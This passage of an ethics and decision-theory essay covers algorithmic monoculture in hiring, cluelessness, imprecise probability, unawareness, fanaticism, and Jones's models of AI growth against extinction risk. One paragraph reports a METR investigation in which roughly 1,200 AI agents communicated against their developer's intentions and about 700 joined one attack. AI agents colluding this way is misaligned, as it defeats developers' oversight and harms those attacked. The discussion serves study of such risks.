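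Training can make models agree more. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The models chose between pairs of invented candidates. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival most of the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Most of the increase probably came from the models agreeing about qualifications, which an employer would welcome. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 20.1 percent of those over 45, compared with 14.5 percent of those under 35.

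### Whether monoculture does any harm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that most of the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If two firms each hire one of three applicants, one applicant ends up without a job whether or not the firms use the same ranking. A shared algorithm changes which applicant is left out but not how many are. The simulations count people who get no interview, but an interview that doesn't lead to a job may be worth little.

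Kim and colleagues' own results partly support this. They simulated firms that kept making offers until they had filled their vacancies. Applicants who found jobs ended up at firms they liked better when the firms shared a model than when they used different ones, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending more applications. When firms ranked applicants independently and at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model.

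The point about numbers is correct for a fixed set of jobs, but not for every use of a shared model. Banks have no fixed number of loans to make, so if they all use one credit model, the loans it denies may not go to anyone else. Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people are unemployed every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm will change its ranking as applicants gain experience, and that a mixture of algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. Both are possible, but an algorithm that reuses old test results, as pymetrics did for most of a year, can't respond to what an applicant has learned since the test.

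In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language models acting for shippers agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Prices, capacity and ratings all responded to what the agents did, so how long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions and not on which models took part. An audit of the models alone would have missed the institutions' effect.

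### A thousand levers

A trolley case can represent the carmaker's decision about merging if one lever sets the switches at a billion junctions, with a tiny chance of a death at each one. This version adds probabilities and a very large number of junctions, but it still has one agent who makes one choice.

A trolley case can represent the torturers or the chicken buyers only if we add more agents. Suppose that a thousand people each have a lever, and the trolley will turn onto a track with five workmen if at least 500 people pull. Your pull changes the outcome only if exactly 499 others pull. If each of the other 999 is as likely to pull as not, the chance of that is about 2.5 percent, and your pull adds about 0.13 expected deaths. If each has a 60 percent chance of pulling, the chance falls below one in ten billion, because at least 500 of them will almost certainly pull anyway. This is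 a collective-action problem to which the trolley adds nothing, and the verdict depends on facts about the other people that no ordinary trolley case contains.

A thought experiment about monoculture, where many employers screen applicants with the same model, needs a different structure. One employer's rejection may do no serious harm if others are willing to hire the applicant, so the case must follow the same person across several employers. The company that supplies the model is much closer to the person at the lever in a trolley problem than any one employer is, because it can change all of the applicant's rejections at once, while an employer that stops using the model changes only its own.

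Groups of AI agents can have either structure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another against their developer's intentions, and that about 700 of them joined one attack. Testing one agent on one choice would not show how it behaves once hundreds of others have joined. If the agents are copies of the same model, an argument that convinces one that its contribution makes no difference will probably convince the rest.

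## Outcomes that nobody can list or give a probability

The examples of the merging cars, the thousand levers and Bob's missile all include the odds of each outcome. An author can stipulate the odds, and a carmaker can measure them once its cars have merged often enough. Someone releasing a new technology has no past outcomes to measure. She may not know whether the chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in twenty, and the disaster that happens may be one she never considered.

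Philosophers distinguish imprecise probability, cluelessness and unawareness. Probabilities are imprecise when the evidence supports a range of numbers and gives no reason to pick one. Cluelessness is the inability to tell which of two acts would have better consequences overall, usually because of their distant effects. Unawareness is the failure to think of a possible outcome at all. An engineer who can't say how likely an old dam is to burst has an imprecise probability, but she knows what would happen if it did. Early factory owners who had never heard of a greenhouse effect were unaware of it, so no range of probabilities would describe their position.

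### Effects in the distant future

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialism cannot guide anybody, because we know almost nothing about most of the consequences of our acts. Greaves's *Cluelessness* shows how far this ignorance extends, using the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, and so delay or hurry other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child and all of that child's descendants will do different things from the people who would otherwise have existed, and these differences matter far more than one safe crossing.

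The good and bad effects of an act are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady leads to the better history.

Greaves considers this harmless for someone who, like Jill with her three drugs, must decide based on the available evidence. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which ignoring her does. The two stories get the same probability and their contributions to expected value cancel exactly, so the choice depends only on the old lady's safety.

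This reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it does lead to contradictions if we apply it without restriction. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the principle gives a probability of one half that it is red when you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth when you list ten colours. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle is false, and that researchers rely on something like it whenever they draw conclusions from a medical trial. Mason (2004) similarly argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that practical rationality needs the principle. This defence seems right for stories that mirror each other as closely as the two about the dictator.

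Other cases have no such symmetry. The Against Malaria Foundation gives away bed nets, and charity evaluators have ranked it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. Saving a child also changes the size of the population, both directly and through its effect on how many children people have later. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and either effect might outweigh the benefit to the child. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like this, where there are reasons to expect better long-run effects from one act, different reasons to expect better effects from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because the arguments that overpopulation is a problem and the arguments that it isn't are not symmetric.

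Greaves admits that going to war, choosing a career and giving up caffeine all have this structure, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. Perhaps would-be donors worry too much, or perhaps the structure doesn't explain their worry. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Lenman's article, argues that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. That may save consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help the donor decide.

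Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks there is a worse problem than ignorance, because there may be no fact about what an act would have led to. Suppose a psychopath considers rigging a doomsday device to go off if a fair coin lands heads. It is true neither that billions of people would die if he did nor that they would survive. A theory that judges acts by what would happen can condemn him only for exposing people to a risk, which understates how bad the act is. Trolley cases avoid this difficulty because their authors stipulate what would happen on the track the driver doesn't take. Judging the act by its probabilities also avoids it, but only because a fair coin has a known probability.

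### A chance between 0.1 and 5 percent

Greaves suggests representing complex cluelessness by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. An invented example shows what this does to a decision. A company can deploy a new system, which gains 10 units of value for certain but loses 1,000 if the system has a hidden fault. Holding back is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of a fault, the expected value of deploying is

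10 − 1,000*p*.

The evidence shows only that *p* is between 0.1 and 5 percent, so the expected value is between +9 and −40. The company breaks even at 1 percent, which is inside the range.

Taking the middle of the range runs into the same problem as the book's colour, because there is more than one middle. Halfway between 0.1 and 5 percent is 2.55 percent, which makes the expected value −15.5, so the company should hold back. But if we measure by ratios, as people often do with small risks, the midpoint is about 0.71 percent, which is about seven times the lower end and a seventh of the upper end. The expected value is then +2.9, so the company should deploy.

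A permissive rule forbids an act only if some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. It allows the company either to deploy or to hold back. Greaves objects that this makes the choice resemble that of Buridan's ass, a donkey that could pick either of two equally good bales of hay without further thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a worry, developed by Andreas Mogensen, that the rule will permit nearly everything if long-run effects make nearly every comparison imprecise.

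The permissive rule also allows a pair of choices that is certain to leave the company worse off than another pair. Suppose that, after deciding whether to deploy, the company can buy a contract that costs 5 and pays 1,000 if tests find the fault. The contract's expected value is between −4 and +45, so the rule lets the company refuse it even after refusing to deploy. The company would then end with 0, whereas deploying and buying the contract would have brought it 5 whether or not the system was faulty. The philosopher Adam Elga uses a similar pair of bets to argue that rational people should always have precise probabilities.

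A worst-case rule compares the lowest expected value of each option. Deploying could have an expected value as low as −40, so under this rule the company should hold back. The answer is definite, but it depends entirely on the top of the probability range. If the range ran from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, the company should deploy, and one pessimistic expert who raised the upper limit to 1.1 percent would reverse that answer. The rule also seems cautious only because we stipulated that holding back is safe. If holding back caused an unknown loss of between 0 and 60, perhaps because the system would have prevented some other harm, the company should deploy under the same rule.

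A softer version gives weight *w* to the worst expected value and the rest to the best. The company should then deploy if

−40*w* + 9(1 − *w*) > 0,

which means if *w* is below about 18 percent. The evidence about faults says nothing about what *w* should be.

A third view is that there is no fact about whether the company may deploy. Some of the probabilities in the range make deploying permissible, others make it wrong, and none of them is the true one. Greaves tentatively prefers this view because it best explains why such decisions are so uncomfortable. However, the company still has to do something, and if such cases are common, people will often be unable to know what they ought to do. The view is still better than a rule that forbids any act with a lower expected value than an alternative at even one probability in the range, because that rule forbids both deploying and holding back.

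### Outcomes missing from the list

*Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, begins with a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep uprooting the plants by hand. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. She hasn't thought of the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself. The example is based on a real release in Australia in the 1920s, which succeeded, though other species introduced there did great damage.

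She can't correct this omission by choosing her probabilities more carefully. If she lowers the chance that the moth will eat the cactus from 80 to 60 percent, the other 20 points go to the possibility that it will ignore the cactus, because her probabilities must add up to one and she has listed no other outcome. A range from 40 to 90 percent has the same defect. The worst-case rule doesn't help either, because the worst outcome she has listed is a wasted moth.

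She might add a catch-all entry, "something else happens", and give it a probability of 1 percent. But to calculate an expected value, she must also give the entry a value. If the company in the earlier example added the same entry, a value of −100 would lower the expected value of deploying by about 1, and a value of −100,000 would lower it by about 1,000. A value of +100,000 would raise it by about 1,000. Choosing among these values requires some idea of what the "something else" is, and anyone who had such an idea could have listed the outcome. Steele and Stefánsson treat a catch-all as only a first attempt at modelling the problem.

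They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore includes both a familiar danger that has slipped someone's mind and a danger for which nobody yet has the concept. A checklist would help only with the first. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* argues that we can treat the whole problem as one of limited thinking power, leaving only ordinary uncertainty. This fits the conservationist well, since she knows what pests are. It is less convincing for early industrialists, who lacked climate science as well as the time to think about it.

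Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can often predict that they will discover new possibilities, but not which ones. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Even its supporters admit that nobody can yet predict the results of using it worldwide. Expecting to discover new possibilities is a reason to prefer acts that can be undone, though it doesn't determine how much to give up for the ability to undo them.

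Thought experiments are badly suited to studying unawareness, because describing an outcome in a case makes the reader aware of it. The nearest substitute is to withhold part of the case, ask for a decision, and then reveal the rest. That could show how people respond to surprises, but the author would still have thought of the surprise in advance.

### Robust options and good procedures

Researchers who work on decisions under deep uncertainty often look for a robust option, one that does acceptably well across the whole range, even if it is rarely the best. Suppose the company could release the system to a limited group of users. It would gain 8 instead of 10, but a fault would cause a loss of only 150. The expected value, 8 − 150*p*, is between +7.85 and +0.5.

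| Rule | Deploy or hold back | With a limited release as well |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Either | Full or limited release |
| Worst case | Hold back | Limited release |
| Indeterminate | No fact about which | Don't hold back; no fact about which release |
| Restrictive | Neither | None of the three |

A limited release is better than holding back at every probability in the range, so most of the disagreement disappears. Finding this option helped more than choosing the right rule. But a robust option may not exist, and an option is robust only against the outcomes and probabilities that somebody considered. For example, limiting the release would protect nobody if a single user could copy the system and pass it on.

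Another approach is to follow a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic, that requires no probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we may be just as clueless about which heuristic will work. Experience can show which heuristics do well in familiar situations with quick results, but it takes much longer to learn how well they handle effects a century away.

The prospects are better if we evaluate a procedure over many uses. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues against Lenman on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't predict the results of any one act. Suppose that each use of a procedure has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and an unforeseeable effect of either +100 or −100, with equal probability. In a single use, the unforeseeable effect is 100 times the size of the benefit. After a million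 uses, the benefits add up to 1,000,000, while the unforeseeable effects typically add up to about 100,000, positive or negative.

This is a good answer to the problem of the old lady, but it doesn't work for the bed nets. Repetition averages out only random effects, and complex cluelessness is a worry about systematic effects, which add up. If each use of the procedure also caused 2 units of hidden harm, a million uses would cause 2,000,000 units, twice the benefit.

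### Tiny chances of extreme outcomes

Even precise probabilities cause trouble when the stakes are enormous, because a large enough payoff can make up for any nonzero probability in an expected value calculation. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two quadrillion future people is worth 2,000 lives in expectation, so it beats saving 1,000 people for certain. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that, at any probability above zero, a large enough payoff is better than a modest one that is certain. Similarly, under moral uncertainty, a theory that someone barely believes can determine what they should do if it attaches extreme importance to the choice.

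These calculations are also extremely sensitive to imprecision. If the chance of saving the two quadrillion people is one in a quadrillion, the expected benefit is only two lives. Nobody is likely to have evidence that could distinguish the two probabilities, but the decision depends on which is right.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. The result then depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A one in 500,000 chance of a fatal fault is above the threshold, but if we list ten ways the fault could happen, each with a chance of one in five million, we ignore all of them. Small chances also add up, as they did for the fleet of merging cars.

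The other way is to put a bound on value, as some absolutists do to represent constraints. Besides making people too cautious about large benefits, a bound can make them reckless about large harms. Suppose that the badness of *n* deaths is

100*n* / (*n* + 1,000,000),

which never reaches 100. A billion deaths then score 99.9. A gamble with a 99 percent chance of killing eight billion people and a 1 percent chance of killing nobody has an expected score of 99.0. Someone with these values would take the gamble to avoid the billion deaths.

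The argument for fanaticism is also better than its name suggests. Imagine two programmes for a million people. One is certain to give a benefit of 1 to one person, chosen at random. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone a benefit of 1.1 and otherwise does nothing. Each person has the same chance of benefiting from either programme but would gain more from the second, so the second is in everyone's interest. Choosing it means giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a huge one, and the same argument works with a billion people or a trillion.

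On the other hand, a fanatic must accept that some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. Suppose a gamble saves two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the expected total is infinite. However many lives the gamble saves, the fanatic would rather trade that result for another try. No available view handles every case well, and it seems wise to distrust any conclusion that rests entirely on a tiny probability.

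### Growth against extinction in Jones's model

Extinction caused by AI is an extreme outcome with a disputed probability. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of it would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent for every year it runs, but each year carries a probability δ that everybody dies. Society chooses the number of years, *T*, to maximise

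e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*)

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of living at consumption level *c*, and death has a utility of zero.

Another year of AI is worth having if the growth it brings, *g*, exceeds δ times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American that value is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. If *g* is 10 percent, society should not start the AI if δ is above 10/6 percent, or about 1.67 percent, a year. If δ is lower, society should run the AI until growing wealth has made life too valuable to risk.

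How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility and there is no upper limit. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Utility is then 6 today and can never exceed 7.

If δ is 1 percent and γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2 instead, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent risk of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, society should not start for either value of γ. Jones describes the values of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up", and our actual uncertainty about the risk surely covers both. The model therefore doesn't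 settle whether society should start, which is the same problem as that of the company whose break-even point lies inside its range.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly extinction risk with a single one at the start, and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk at which AI is still the better choice in the model.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
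|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth, half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1, the model implies that infinite consumption is worth any risk of extinction short of certainty. This is a form of fanaticism, and Jones finds it unappealing. If γ is 2, infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7, which would justify a one in seven risk if people otherwise stayed as rich as they are now. Ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the highest justifiable risk is one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

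A bound is much easier to defend here than it was for rescues, because a tenth car is worth less to its owner than the first. With γ at 2 or 3, longer lives change the result much more than extra wealth does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the bound on the value of consumption does not limit the value of those extra years. Discounting the future less strengthens the effect. When Jones did this, the limit for infinite consumption with γ at 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without the health gains, but rose from 30 to 91 percent with them.

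The model treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the limits. He adds that poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 on the model's scale. If δ were 2 percent, that person would want to run the AI for about five years, while the average American would refuse to start. Both would face the same risk of extinction, unlike the danger on a road, which a car can shift slightly from a cyclist to a passenger.

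Both models also limit the choice to how much AI to use at a given level of risk. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk, and that waiting for it could be better than proceeding now. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added the option of a pause to the model. In the version corrected in August 2025, some pause is optimal for certain parameter values.

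Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much to spend on AI safety. His main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, even if future generations are given no weight. The figure is so high because American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head. Because the calculation includes only people alive today, it doesn't depend on guesses about the distant future or on tiny chances of saving quadrillions of people.

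To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with different parameters, treating every risk between 0 and 2 percent as equally likely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Treating every value in a range as equally likely is a precise assumption, much like taking the midpoint. The average is also not quite a recommendation, because a government must choose one budget without knowing which simulation resembles the real world, and the best single budget may not equal the average of the best budgets across simulations.

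Jones's more recent work casts doubt on the assumption of 10 percent growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated nearly all the "weak links", the tasks that hold production back. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reads the essay as predicting only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarizing research by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, reports a 75-year delay before any explosive growth, which might leave time to deal with the dangers.

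Weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone can do enormous damage by using AI to break a single link, such as the financial system. If growth were 5 percent instead of 10 while the yearly risk of extinction stayed at 1 percent, the best choice in the simpler model would be never to start the AI, whether γ was 1, 2 or 3.
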